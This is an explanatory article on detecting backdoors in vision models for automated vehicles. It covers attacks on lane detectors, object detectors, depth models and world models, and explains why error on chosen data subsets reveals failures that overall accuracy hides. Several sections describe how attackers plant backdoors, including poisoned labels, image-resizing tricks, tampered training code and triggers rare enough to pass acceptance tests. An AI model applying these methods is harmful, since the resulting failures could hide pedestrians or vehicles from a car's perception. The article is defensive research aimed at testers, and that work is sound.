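# Detecting backdoors in vision models by measuring error on chosen subsets of data

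## Backdoors in vision models and the scores used to test them

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker puts into a machine-learning model and that appears only under a condition the attacker chooses. In vision models, that condition is usually something in the image, such as a sticker, a certain object or a type of scene. On all other images, the model performs about as well as one without a backdoor, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

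A depth-estimation model takes a single photograph and produces a depth map, which gives the distance from the camera to whatever each pixel shows. An automated vehicle can use this map to keep its distance from the car in front. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BadDepth*, trained depth models that get distances right on ordinary road images, except that a car with a plain white patch on its rear vanishes from the depth map. The rest of the map stays roughly correct, but braking software that relied on it would not detect the missing car.

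The white patch is this backdoor's trigger, meaning the pattern, object or scene condition that activates it. An image without the trigger is a clean image. Guo and colleagues planted the backdoor by changing only the training data. They put the patch on cars in 10% of the training images and erased those cars from the matching depth maps. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered or added, which here is 10%.

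The attack success rate describes how reliably a backdoor works. It is the share of triggered images on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a model that assigns labels, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr_{x \sim D_{\text{test}}}\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

where $f$ is the model, $T$ adds the trigger to an image $x$ from the test set, and $y_{\text{target}}$ is the label the attacker is after. Read literally, the formula includes images that belong to the target class anyway. With ten equally common classes, a flawless honest model that ignored the trigger would have an attack success rate of 10%, so it is safer to leave the target class out before computing the figure.

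### BadNets, the 2017 origin

Researchers generally count the attack that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described in *BadNets* as the first backdoor in a modern neural network. They were worried about outsourced training, in which a user without enough computing power sends a network design and a training set to a contractor. The user accepts the trained model if its accuracy on held-out images reaches an agreed level. A malicious contractor therefore has to reach that level while making the model fail on inputs with a secret property. The held-out images are clean, so they don't test for this failure, and Gu and colleagues concluded that validation on clean images alone cannot detect the attack.

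Gu and colleagues' best-known experiment used US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They added training images of stop signs that bore a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note and were labelled "speed limit". The model then classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without these images. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified a photograph of it as "speed limit" with 95% confidence.

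The averages hide changes in accuracy on individual types of sign. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose from 91.0% to 93.3%. When the trigger was a small picture of a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell to 76.3%, twelve points below the model without a backdoor, although average accuracy fell only three points. The backdoor may have caused this drop, but the comparison uses only one model without a backdoor. We therefore can't tell how much accuracy on speed-limit signs would vary between training runs even if no backdoor were present.

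Abbasi and colleagues list later triggers that an attacker blends faintly over the whole image, triggers that slightly warp its geometry, and triggers that a generator computes separately for each image. Some attacks leave every poisoned image with its correct label. Research on defences has changed more slowly. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and found that most evaluations still use simple, visible patches. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes), while only about a fifth of the papers used the much harder ImageNet-1K. Most published evidence on finding backdoors therefore comes from patches stamped on small images, which are quite different from real scenes such as a road at night.

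### What the models put out, and how to score it

An image classifier takes in one image and puts out a probability for each class it knows; the class with the highest probability is its label. Accuracy is the share of correct labels,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

where $y_i$ is the true label of image $x_i$ and the bracket counts 1 if the two agree and 0 if they do not. Computed over the whole test set, without regard to what kinds of image are in it, this is the overall accuracy.

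An object detector must also locate each object in an image, which may contain many. It outputs a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Testers compare a box with the true box using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. A common rule accepts a box if its class is right and its IoU is at least 0.5. Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more boxes, so the detector finds more of the true objects (higher recall) but usually produces more wrong boxes (lower precision). The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for one class, and the mean over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP), the usual headline score.

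*ODPure* (2026) defines three forms of backdoor in a detector: the detector gives an object the wrong label, misses it altogether, or puts a box around an object that does not exist. mAP is not very sensitive to any of them. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) observed in *BadDet* that mAP hardly changes when a detector loses the objects of one class among many. With twenty classes, for example, a detector whose average precision on pedestrians fell from 0.8 to zero would lose 0.04 of mAP.

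Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out in *BadDet+* that mAP can also fall for reasons other than vanished objects, such as the detector drawing two boxes around one object or placing its boxes badly. They instead count the triggered objects that the detector missed. For attacks that change an object's label, they found that even the attack success rate can mislead. When they ran the mislabelling attack from *BadDet* on one detector, the attacker's label appeared on 99.5% of triggered objects, but the detector also kept a box with the correct label on 75.9% of them. Whether that is a successful attack depends on how the vehicle's software handles two contradictory boxes.

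Depth estimates are scored by how far they are from the true distance, rather than as right or wrong. The modern form of the task goes back to Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014), who trained a neural network to produce a depth map from a single image. The true distances have to be measured with another instrument. In KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings, this is a rotating laser scanner on the car, which returns scattered points and covers only the lower part of the picture. Scores are therefore computed only over the pixels that have a true depth. Eigen and colleagues note that values tend to be missing near object edges, windows and shiny surfaces, all of which are common on cars.

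Three scores recur in what follows. Let $d_i$ be the true depth at pixel $i$, $\hat d_i$ the model's estimate, and $N$ the number of pixels with a true depth. The definitions, as *Pyramid Feature Attention Network for Monocular Depth Prediction* (2024) gives them, are

$$\text{d1} = \text{share of pixels with } \max\left(\frac{\hat d_i}{d_i}, \frac{d_i}{\hat d_i}\right) < 1.25$$

$$\text{AbsRel} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\hat d_i - d_i|}{d_i} \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat d_i - d_i)^2}$$

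d1 is the share of pixels whose estimated depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, and higher is better. AbsRel is the mean error as a fraction of the true depth, and RMSE is the root mean squared error in metres. Lower is better for both.

### The scores on four pixels

Suppose an image has just four pixels, and a backdoored model replaces a triggered car with the background behind it.

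| Pixel | True depth | Estimate, clean image | Estimate, trigger on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 5 m | 5 m | 5 m |
| Car | 10 m | 11 m | 40 m |
| Wall | 20 m | 22 m | 22 m |
| Trees | 40 m | 44 m | 44 m |

On the clean image, every estimate is within a factor of 1.1, so d1 is 1. AbsRel is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.075, and RMSE is √((0 + 1 + 4 + 16)/4), or about 2.3 m. With the trigger present, the estimate for the car pixel is off by a factor of four, so d1 is 3/4 = 0.75. AbsRel is (0 + 3 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.8, and RMSE is √((0 + 900 + 4 + 16)/4), or about 15.2 m. Accuracy can be computed on the same pixels if a classifier labels each one. If it labels the car as trees and gets the other three pixels right, its accuracy is 3/4 = 0.75.

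The scores react very differently to the same fault. The car accounts for 900 of the 920 square metres in RMSE's sum of squared errors. AbsRel also responds strongly, but only in one direction, because an estimate that is too far can add any amount to the sum, while one that is too near can add at most 1. d1 doesn't measure the size of a miss. If the model had put the car at 13 m, a comparatively harmless error, d1 would still be 0.75, while RMSE would be 2.7 m.

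Papers may also compute a score of the same name differently. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) computes each score per image and then averages over the images, whereas *Sparse-to-Continuous* (2018) computes it over the pooled valid pixels of all images. For two images with the same number of pixels and RMSEs of 2 m and 14 m, the first method gives 8 m and the second 10 m. *Sparse-to-Continuous* also restricts depths to 0–50 m or 0–80 m, which changes the scores.

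A bigger problem is alignment, which stretches or shifts the estimated depth map to fit the true one before scoring it. Many evaluations do this because a single photograph cannot settle the overall scale of a scene; a miniature replica would look identical. Wu, Nugent and colleagues (2025), in *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation*, show that the resulting scores are unaffected by distortions that the alignment removes. If a backdoor's trigger doubled every estimated distance, a score that allows stretching would not change. Wu and colleagues doubt that a single ideal score exists, and think the best choice probably depends on the application. For a vehicle, which has to stop within a certain number of metres, unaligned scores seem the natural choice.

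### Three kinds of trigger

These scores can expose a backdoor only if some test images set it off. When error is measured on a subset, some of those images must be in the subset. A subset (also called a "slice" in the literature) is a part of the test data picked out by a stated property, such as night images or pixels on vehicles. Triggers differ greatly in how likely they are to appear in the test data.

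Many triggers are added patterns, like the yellow square on the stop sign. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) distinguishes these from other triggers using the set $X$ of ordinary inputs and the set $X^*$ of inputs with the trigger. For an added pattern, the two sets do not overlap. Attackers can make sure of this. In their experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner was dark in every ordinary image before putting the trigger there, so that no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident.

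In a semantic backdoor, by contrast, the trigger is natural image content, and $X^*$ lies inside $X$. The backdoor fires whenever an unmodified image contains the right object or scene. The experiments in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) used CIFAR-10 and made a model label certain cars as birds. The triggers were green cars (30 images in the dataset), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of a vertically striped wall (12). On images with the trigger, the attacker's label contradicts the correct label, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that $X^*$ must be a small part of $X$ for the model to do well on both tasks. Such rare triggers also make testing harder. Thirty green cars among 50,000 training images would mean about six in a test set of 10,000, too few for a reliable error rate.

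The attacker can go further and use a feature that never occurs without their help, such as the special hat mentioned in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) defines semantic backdoors by natural inputs from outside the model's task. An attacker has good reason to choose content that barely overlaps with the task, because any overlap lowers accuracy on the original data. For testing, whether the test data contain the trigger matters more than how the trigger looks. A trigger of this sort may look natural and still be as absent from the test set as a yellow square.

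Finally, some attacks use no trigger. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the subpopulation attack, in which poisoned training data make the model fail on a natural group of inputs, with no change to any input at test time. Jagielski and colleagues treat this as separate from backdoors, but the tester has much the same problem as with a semantic backdoor, because the model has a high error on some group of ordinary images and the tester doesn't know which group.

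Subset tests can directly detect semantic backdoors and subpopulation attacks if the test data include enough affected images with correct labels or depths, and if the tester thinks to group images by the right property. They cannot directly detect backdoors triggered by an added pattern, because clean images do not contain the pattern. The tester can only guess the pattern and paste it into images, or look for side effects on clean images, such as the drop in accuracy on speed-limit signs in *BadNets*.

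## Who could plant a backdoor in a vehicle's perception, and what a tester can see

Perception is the part of an automated vehicle's software that uses camera images and other sensor data to identify lanes and objects and estimate distances. Most developers don't build all of it themselves. They buy labelled images, start from models released by others, pay contractors to run training and use code from many sources. An attacker could plant a backdoor at any of these points. Where the attacker does this affects which triggers are practical and which tests the developer can still trust.

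### What the attacker controls

An attacker with the least access can alter only training data. This might be a contributor to a public dataset or a company paid to label images. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) assumed such an attacker in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Lane detection means finding lane boundaries in a camera image. The attacker doesn't know which type of lane detector the developer will train and can't influence the training in other ways. The trigger therefore has to be something that almost any model will learn from a few altered images and that someone can put on a real road. Ordinary objects work well, but a faint pattern over the whole image doesn't, because nobody can lay one over everything a moving car's camera sees.

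Anyone who checks the data might notice wrong labels. Han and colleagues avoided this by exploiting image resizing. Training software shrinks large photographs to a fixed size, and some pixels affect the smaller copy much more than others. The attacker alters a photograph of a right-hand bend so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the smaller copy shows a left-hand bend with the trigger in it. The right-hand label still matches the photograph an inspector sees, but it is wrong for the copy the model trains on. The attacker has to know the developer's resizing function, but 20 of the 21 open-source lane detectors that Han and colleagues examined used one of two common functions, so an attacker can prepare images for both.

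A contractor who trains the model for a client, as in *BadNets*, can both add images and change the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. This extra control mattered in *Dangerous Cloak*, where Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to make object detectors overlook people wearing a certain T-shirt. Altering the data was enough for three detectors, but on a fourth, Faster R-CNN, it hid the wearer in only 14% of frames on average. Faster R-CNN proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. Ma and colleagues think that it treated the unlabelled wearer as one of many background regions and seldom selected that region for training. When they changed the training procedure to select it more often, and added a loss that made the wearer resemble a blank patch, the figure rose to 94%.

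An attacker who releases a finished model has the same freedom during training, but a developer who downloads the model will usually train it further. The backdoor has to survive this further training, so the attacker needs a rough idea of what the developer will use the model for. Ma and colleagues simulated a developer who downloads a backdoored detector and trains it to recognise elephants and stop signs as well as its original 20 classes. The T-shirt still hid its wearer in 79% of frames on average, down from 99%.

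An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the developer's own training code, for example by tampering with a third-party package. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did this in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. Their altered code creates images containing the trigger during training and adds a loss that rewards the backdoor. The attacker has to know the task but never sees the data or the finished model. Added patterns are the easiest triggers to use, because a few lines of code can stamp one on any image, while inserting a realistic object takes much more work. A search of the stored training images would not find the triggered ones, because the code never saves them.

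### What the tester can see

At a minimum, a tester can run images through the model and read its outputs. Even without labels, the tester can paste a suspected trigger into an image and see whether the output changes. With clean, correctly labeled images, the tester can also measure error on subsets of them. These images should come from a source the attacker could not influence. If one vendor supplied both the training data and the test data, the test set may contain triggered images with the attacker's labels, and a backdoored model's wrong outputs on those images would be counted as correct.

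A tester who also has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can search for a trigger directly. For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images to that class, and it flags a class if the pattern is unusually small. Han and colleagues point out that this does not work for lane detectors, which output points along a line and have no classes to search. Depth models also have no classes, so the method does not work for them either.

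A tester who has the training recipe (the data, code and settings) can inspect the data and retrain the model. For subset tests, the most useful thing to have is a reference model, trained in a trusted way on the same task, which shows how large the error on a subset normally is. But a reference model is only as trustworthy as the recipe used to train it. Han and colleagues designed their poisoned data to plant the backdoor in any lane detector trained on it. A reference model trained on the same data would therefore fail on the same images, making the failure wrongly appear normal.

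| Attacker controls | Tester has outputs and clean labelled images | Tester also has the weights | Tester also has the training recipe | Tester has a trusted reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset or labels | Subset tests, with test images from another source | Trigger search, if the model has classes | Check images and labels, including after resizing; retrain without a suspect source | Compare subsets, if the reference used other data |
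| Outsourced training run | Subset tests on images the contractor never had | Trigger search, though the contractor may have trained the model to evade it | Retrain on the client's own copy of the data | Compare subsets; the client's own data can train the reference |
| Released weights | Subset tests on the developer's own images | Trigger search; train further and test again | Rarely possible, because the original data are often unavailable | Compare subsets with a model from an unrelated source |
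| Developer's training code | Subset tests, with separate scoring code | Trigger search, if the model has classes | Review the code; retrain with independent code | Compare subsets, if the reference used other code |

Subset tests appear in every row because they need only the model's outputs and labelled images. The published driving attacks differ a lot in how likely those images are to include the trigger or something close to it.

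### Lane detectors, 2022 and 2024

Han and colleagues built the first backdoor for lane detection in 2022. The trigger was two traffic cones, one upright and one on its side, close together in the neighbouring lane near the boundary. Both their arrangement and their position had to match. The researchers added the cones to between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public set of road recordings, and redrew a lane boundary to lead the wrong way.

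The measure of the effect was the angle between the direction the car should take and the direction that the predicted lanes implied. On clean images, this angle averaged under 3 degrees for every model, with or without the backdoor. With the cones in view, it averaged between 18.5 and 25.7 degrees, depending on the type of lane detector. Twenty altered images, about 0.6% of the training set, worked almost as well as a hundred.

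The researchers then set out real cones in a car park and on a road, and tested a small unmanned ground vehicle and a development car running Baidu's Apollo driving software. The ground vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned left and hit roadside trees.

Cones are common in road data, but Han and colleagues did not find this arrangement in widely used driving datasets. The error on a subset of all images with cones would therefore probably be normal. A car that clips a row of cones at roadworks could leave a similar arrangement, though, so a large fleet might eventually encounter the trigger by accident.

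Two years later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) that the cone trigger was fragile. They measured the share of lane points that a model put within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted them. For one lane detector, this share fell from 94% to 55% when the cones were in a different place in the image. Moving the cones probably weakened the attack more than these figures suggest, because several attacks that appear to have failed completely still scored about 53%.

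A moving car's view changes constantly, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues chose mud as a trigger because it has no fixed shape. Their attack, BadLANE, scatters 900 brown pixels, about 0.1% of the image, at random within a small square. They altered 10% of the training images this way and, in their main experiment, shifted the lane labels 60 pixels to one side. This attacker needs to know more than the one with the cones, because keeping the trigger working in rain, shadow and bright sun involves first training an image generator with the help of a clean lane detector of the type under attack. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point for three of the four lane detectors tested, and by about two points for the fourth.

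The physical test used a small robot car driving at 1 km/h along a straight indoor track. Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran the car 20 times for each combination of three road conditions and three camera or lighting set-ups.

| Condition | Runs in which the car left its lane |
|---|---|
| Clean road and clean lens | 5–10% |
| Mud-patterned stickers on the road | 90–95% |
| Dirt on up to 10% of the lens | 75–85% |

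All 180 runs used the backdoored model. A model without the backdoor might also do badly with a dirty lens, so these trials don't show how much of the result in the last row is due to the backdoor. A tester would have the same problem and need a reference model to resolve it.

Unlike the cones, mud certainly turns up in normal driving. Zhang, Liu and colleagues pasted in ten pictures of mud that the models had not seen in training, and these also set off the backdoor. A tester would have good reason to check images with mud on the road or dirt on the lens anyway, because both are known hazards for cameras. The main obstacle is finding enough of these images with correct lane labels.

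### Object detectors, 2022 and 2024

In their experiments, Ma and colleagues used a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, which they bought online for about $3.50. They added about 500 images to the training set, roughly 3% of the total, and drew a box around everyone except the person in the blue shirt. Some images showed people in black or yellow versions of the shirt, who did get boxes, so the detectors had to learn the combination of colour and bear.

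Ma and colleagues tested the result on 19 phone videos, about 11,800 frames, filmed indoors, outdoors, at the entrance to an underground car park and among crowds. For the three detectors that could be fooled by altered data alone, the wearer was invisible in more than 98% of frames on average in most settings, but in only 90.5% for one detector indoors. When the wearer turned round and the bear went out of view, the detectors detected the wearer again. None of these tests involved a vehicle, but the videos did cover changes of distance, angle and lighting, which also matter for a car's camera.

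A subset of all people would not reveal this backdoor, because the average precision for people on clean images differed by about one point or less between the clean and backdoored versions of each detector. A tester would have to group people by clothing, and a driving dataset is unlikely to contain enough people in this shirt to measure the detector's error on them. Ma and colleagues also imagine an attacker who uses a company's uniform as the trigger. Recordings made near that company would contain the trigger many times, and a subset of pedestrians in uniform could reveal the backdoor.

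In *Detector Collapse* (2024), Zhang, Hu and colleagues disrupted detection across the whole image rather than for a single person or object. Their attacker controls the entire training run, as a contractor or the supplier of a pretrained model, and needs no false labels. Extra terms in the loss train the detector to respond to a trigger anywhere in the image. In one version, the detector then fills the image with boxes around objects that don't exist, and in the other it misses nearly every object.

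Zhang, Hu and colleagues used a chessboard pattern as the trigger and measured mean average precision (mAP) on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. On clean images, a YOLOv5 detector without a backdoor scored 35.3, and the two backdoored versions scored 34.5 and 34.1. On triggered images, the backdoored versions scored 2.1 and 8.5. The false boxes also increased the time to process one image on a fast graphics card from 5 to 114 milliseconds, which could by itself delay a vehicle's reaction.

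The physical test used a real basketball. The researchers trained the detector on many generated pictures of basketballs so that it would recognise one from any side. They then filmed the ball from various angles at distances of one to five metres. The attack worked in about three-quarters of frames on average. A detector trained on one fixed basketball picture failed much more often when the view changed. A car at normal road speeds needs far more than five metres to stop, so the trials do not show whether the attack would work at the distances that matter for driving.

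Basketballs appear near roads, and COCO has a class for sports balls. A subset of images containing balls should expose this backdoor quickly, provided the tester scores every object in those images. A tester who scored only the balls could still see a fault, but would not see that the model had also stopped detecting all the cars and people.

### BadDreamer and models that predict the road ahead

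Some newer driving systems include a world model, which predicts how the scene in front of the vehicle will develop. A planner then uses the world model's internal representation of that future to choose a path. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, June 2026) showed that an attacker can change the planner's behavior by planting a backdoor in the world model, without touching the planner's training data.

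The attacker supplies some of the video clips that a developer uses to fine-tune the world model. In each clip, the model sees four frames and has to predict the next four. The attacker adds an oncoming delivery rider in yellow to the first four frames and leaves the last four unchanged, so the frames the model has to predict are real and look normal. Because the original clip had no rider, the model learns that a rider like this one is about to vanish.

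Shuai and colleagues tested this on clips from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and altered 5% of the clips used for fine-tuning. When the rider was visible in all four input frames, the backdoored world model left the rider out of all four predicted frames in 92.5% of cases, compared with 18.8% for a model fine-tuned only on clean clips. The planner then planned to keep going when it should have slowed or stopped in 90.3% of cases, compared with 17.5% with the clean world model. On clips without the rider, the backdoored system scored slightly better than the clean one on image quality and planned path accuracy.

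Shuai and colleagues ran the system on recorded clips and did not let it drive, in simulation or on a road, so their results don't show whether it would correct itself as the rider came closer.

Whether normal road data contain the trigger depends on where they were recorded, since only some delivery companies dress their riders in yellow. A test might not need the exact trigger, though. Shuai and colleagues also tried a rider in blue and a yellow bicycle. The complete failure, in which the road user disappeared and the planner kept going, happened in 24.6% of cases with the blue rider and 31.4% with the yellow bicycle, compared with 86.2% for the intended trigger. With the clean world model, the intended trigger led to this failure in 12.5% of cases. If a clean model's failure rate is about the same on the look-alikes, a backdoored model would fail two or three times as often as normal on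 a broad subset of riders and bicycles. Shuai and colleagues assume a defender who mainly checks performance on clean clips and does not search rare conditions thoroughly. Testing by type of road user would improve on that with fairly little extra effort.

### What other sensors and the planner catch

Many automated vehicles combine cameras with lidar (a laser scanner) and radar. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describes two main ways of combining sensors. In early fusion, one model receives data from all the sensors. In late fusion, each sensor has its own model and the system then matches their results, for example by checking whether a detection box from the lidar overlaps one from the camera.

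Suppose a backdoor makes a camera detector overlook the person in the blue T-shirt. Lidar measures shape and distance, so a lidar detector without a backdoor should still find the person. Whether the vehicle brakes then depends on how late fusion handles disagreement between the two detectors. If the system accepts any object that either one detects, it still registers the person. If it requires both to agree, which reduces braking for objects that aren't there, the backdoor in the camera detector is enough to make the system miss the person.

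Early fusion could be more vulnerable to poisoned labels. If annotators label each scene once for all the sensors, leaving out the box around the wearer could teach the combined model to ignore the laser points too whenever the shirt is in view. Radar does not help with lane markings, because they are paint on a flat surface, so a vehicle may need a detailed map to detect that its camera has misplaced a lane.

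There is little evidence on how much fusion helps in practice. Sixteen of the 48 studies propose it as a defence, but Khan and colleagues found that these proposals often come without a test of whether fusion would stop the attack. They classify only three of the studies as data poisoning, and just one of those, the cone attack, concerns a camera. Most of the other studies cover attacks that tamper with what a sensor receives while the vehicle is driving. A backdoor differs because the attacker can prepare it long before the drive and may be able to put one in more than one model.

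The planner is a weaker safeguard than a second sensor. Khan and colleagues describe a chain of stages that each rely on the previous one being correct, and Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, argue that perception errors can grow as they pass through later stages. The planner in *BadDreamer* had learned only from clean data and still acted on the false prediction. Tracking objects over time can fill the gap when the detector misses someone for a frame or two, but it would help little against the T-shirt, which often hid its wearer in every frame of a video.

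If lidar prevents a collision on the test track, the camera model's backdoor may still cause one later, when the lidar fails or cannot help. Testers should therefore measure error on the camera model alone as well as on the complete vehicle.

### Real vehicles and the rules that apply to them

In all the cases above, researchers planted the backdoor in their own models. A backdoor in a vehicle on sale would be difficult to identify from an accident, because a missed pedestrian would look the same whether the failure was planted or ordinary. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes involving automated vehicles reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but nobody can tell from a crash count whether any of the failures were planted. Investigators would need the model and a way to reproduce the failure, and probably also the training data or code to show that someone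 had caused it deliberately.

Existing rules rely mostly on manufacturers' own procedures to deal with the risk of backdoors. UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU, Japan and others use when approving new vehicle types, requires manufacturers to assess cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, and to test whether their security measures work. A manufacturer that counts poisoned training data among its risks would have to address it, but the regulation does not prescribe a method for doing so or a test for backdoors in perception models.

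The EU's AI Act addresses the threat more explicitly. It calls for measures in high-risk AI systems, where appropriate, to prevent and detect poisoned training data and tampered pretrained components. But most of the act does not apply directly to AI in vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle-approval law. Instead, the European Commission must take the act's requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components under that law.

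## Why overall accuracy hides a backdoor

A failure on a small share of the test images barely changes overall accuracy. A tester therefore needs more images to detect the failure from overall accuracy than from accuracy on the affected images alone.

### How far a rare failure moves the average

Suppose a share $p$ of the test images meet some condition, such as being taken at night. A model without a backdoor has an error rate of $e_{\text{in}}$ on these images and $e_{\text{out}}$ on the rest, so its overall error is

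$$E = p\,e_{\text{in}} + (1-p)\,e_{\text{out}}$$

If a backdoor raises the error on the night images by $\Delta$ and changes nothing else, the overall error becomes

$$E' = p\,(e_{\text{in}} + \Delta) + (1-p)\,e_{\text{out}} = E + p\Delta$$

The overall error therefore rises by $p\Delta$. Since $\Delta$ can't exceed 100 percentage points, a condition that covers 0.1% of the test images can add at most 0.1 points to the overall error. The same formula applies to scores averaged over pixels, such as depth scores, where $p$ is the share of pixels.

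An attacker can choose a trigger rare enough to keep the loss in overall accuracy within the client's tolerance. If the client accepts any model within half a percentage point of the agreed accuracy, a backdoored model can mislabel every image containing a trigger as common as one image in 200 and still pass. If the trigger is as rare as the green cars in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, mislabeling every image that contains it lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 percentage points.

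For an added pattern, $p$ is zero on clean images, and so is $p\Delta$. Testing on even a million more clean images would not reveal how badly the model fails when the pattern is present.

Planting a backdoor can also change the error on all the other images by $\delta$, which makes the total change in error $p\Delta + (1-p)\delta$. Because $1-p$ is close to 1, even a small $\delta$ can cancel or outweigh $p\Delta$. When the trigger is a pattern added to images, a clean test set can measure only $\delta$.

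### A worked example

Suppose a model without a backdoor has a 5% error rate on a test set of 10,000 images, both overall and under the condition in question. A backdoor raises the error under that condition to 60%, so $\Delta$ is 55 percentage points.

| | 1% of images meet the condition | 0.1% of images meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Affected images | 100 | 10 |
| Expected errors among them without the backdoor | 5 | 0.5 |
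| Errors among them with the backdoor | 60 | 6 |
| Overall error with the backdoor | 5.55% | 5.055% |
| Rise in overall error, in standard errors | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The standard error is the typical gap between an error rate measured on a random sample and the true rate. Here it is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 / 10{,}000}$, or about 0.22 percentage points.

In the 1% case, a model whose true error is 5% would show an error of 5.55% or more roughly one time in 150. A careful tester might be suspicious but would not know where to look. In the 0.1% case, the same model would show an error of 5.055% or more about 40% of the time, so the result gives no reason for suspicion.

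The errors are much easier to notice in the ten affected images alone. If each had a 5% chance of being misclassified, six or more would be misclassified about three times in a million. That is rare enough to stand out even after the tester corrects for having checked many subsets.

This calculation assumes that the normal error rate under the condition is 5%. But rare conditions are often difficult for models without a backdoor too. If such a model got 30% of these images wrong, it would make six or more errors in ten images about one time in 20. Testing a reference model would show whether 5% or 30% is normal here.

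### How many images each test needs

Suppose the tester wants the rise in error to equal $z$ standard errors. If the normal error $e$ is the same inside and outside the subset, the number of images needed is roughly

$$n_{\text{overall}} = \frac{z^2\,e(1-e)}{(p\Delta)^2} \qquad\qquad n_{\text{subset}} = \frac{z^2\,e(1-e)}{\Delta^2}$$

Detecting the failure in the overall error therefore takes $1/p^2$ times as many images as detecting it inside the subset. If the tester can only find subset images by random sampling, collecting $n_{\text{subset}}$ of them requires drawing $n_{\text{subset}}/p$ images, and the advantage shrinks to a factor of $1/p$.

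For the backdoor in the worked example, a rise of three standard errors in the overall error would take about 14,000 images if the condition covers 1% of them, and 1.4 million if it covers 0.1%. Inside the subset, the formula gives fewer than two images, which is too few for the approximation behind it to hold. A milder backdoor that raises the error from 5% to 15% makes a better comparison:

| Share of images that meet the condition | Images needed inside the subset | Random images needed to find them | Images needed to see the rise in overall error |
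|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43 | 4,300 | 430,000 |
| 0.1% | 43 | 43,000 | 43 million |

To catch the failure nearly every time, a tester would need more images than this in every column. The overall test also needs a correct label for every image, whereas someone who searches 43,000 random images for the condition has to label only the 43 that meet it. For conditions such as night or rain, a tester may be able to find the right images from the time and place of recording, without a random search.

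### Variation between training runs

Training adds noise beyond that from the choice of test images. It usually starts from random weights and takes the training images in random order, so two runs without tampering on the same data produce models with slightly different accuracy.

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network 10,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. On ImageNet, the standard deviation was about 0.1 points over 50 seeds, but Picard thinks this understates the variation because all the runs started from the same pretrained weights.

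A larger test set removes much of this variation, but not all of it. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 points. Nearly all of this came from borderline images that some runs got right and others got wrong, such as one classified correctly in 36% of runs. Errors on different images were almost independent, so they average out as the test set grows. Jordan estimated that an unlimited test set would leave a standard deviation of 0.033 points. For ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 0.118 and 0.034 points.

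This remainder limits what overall accuracy can detect. The milder backdoor in the table above, on a condition that covers 0.1% of images, raises overall error by 0.01 points. That is less than a third of the standard deviation between honest runs, 0.033 points, so even 43 million labelled images would not reveal it. The more severe backdoor from the worked example adds 0.055 points at the same rarity. That is 1.7 standard deviations, but only if the tester has averaged enough reference models to know the normal error almost exactly.

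The limit is higher when the test images differ from the training images. Jordan also tested 1,000 ImageNet models on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes, and estimated a remaining standard deviation of 0.257 points. A driving model tested in a country where it was not trained may vary similarly. With that much variation, the 0.55-point rise from the 1% case would be only about two standard deviations.

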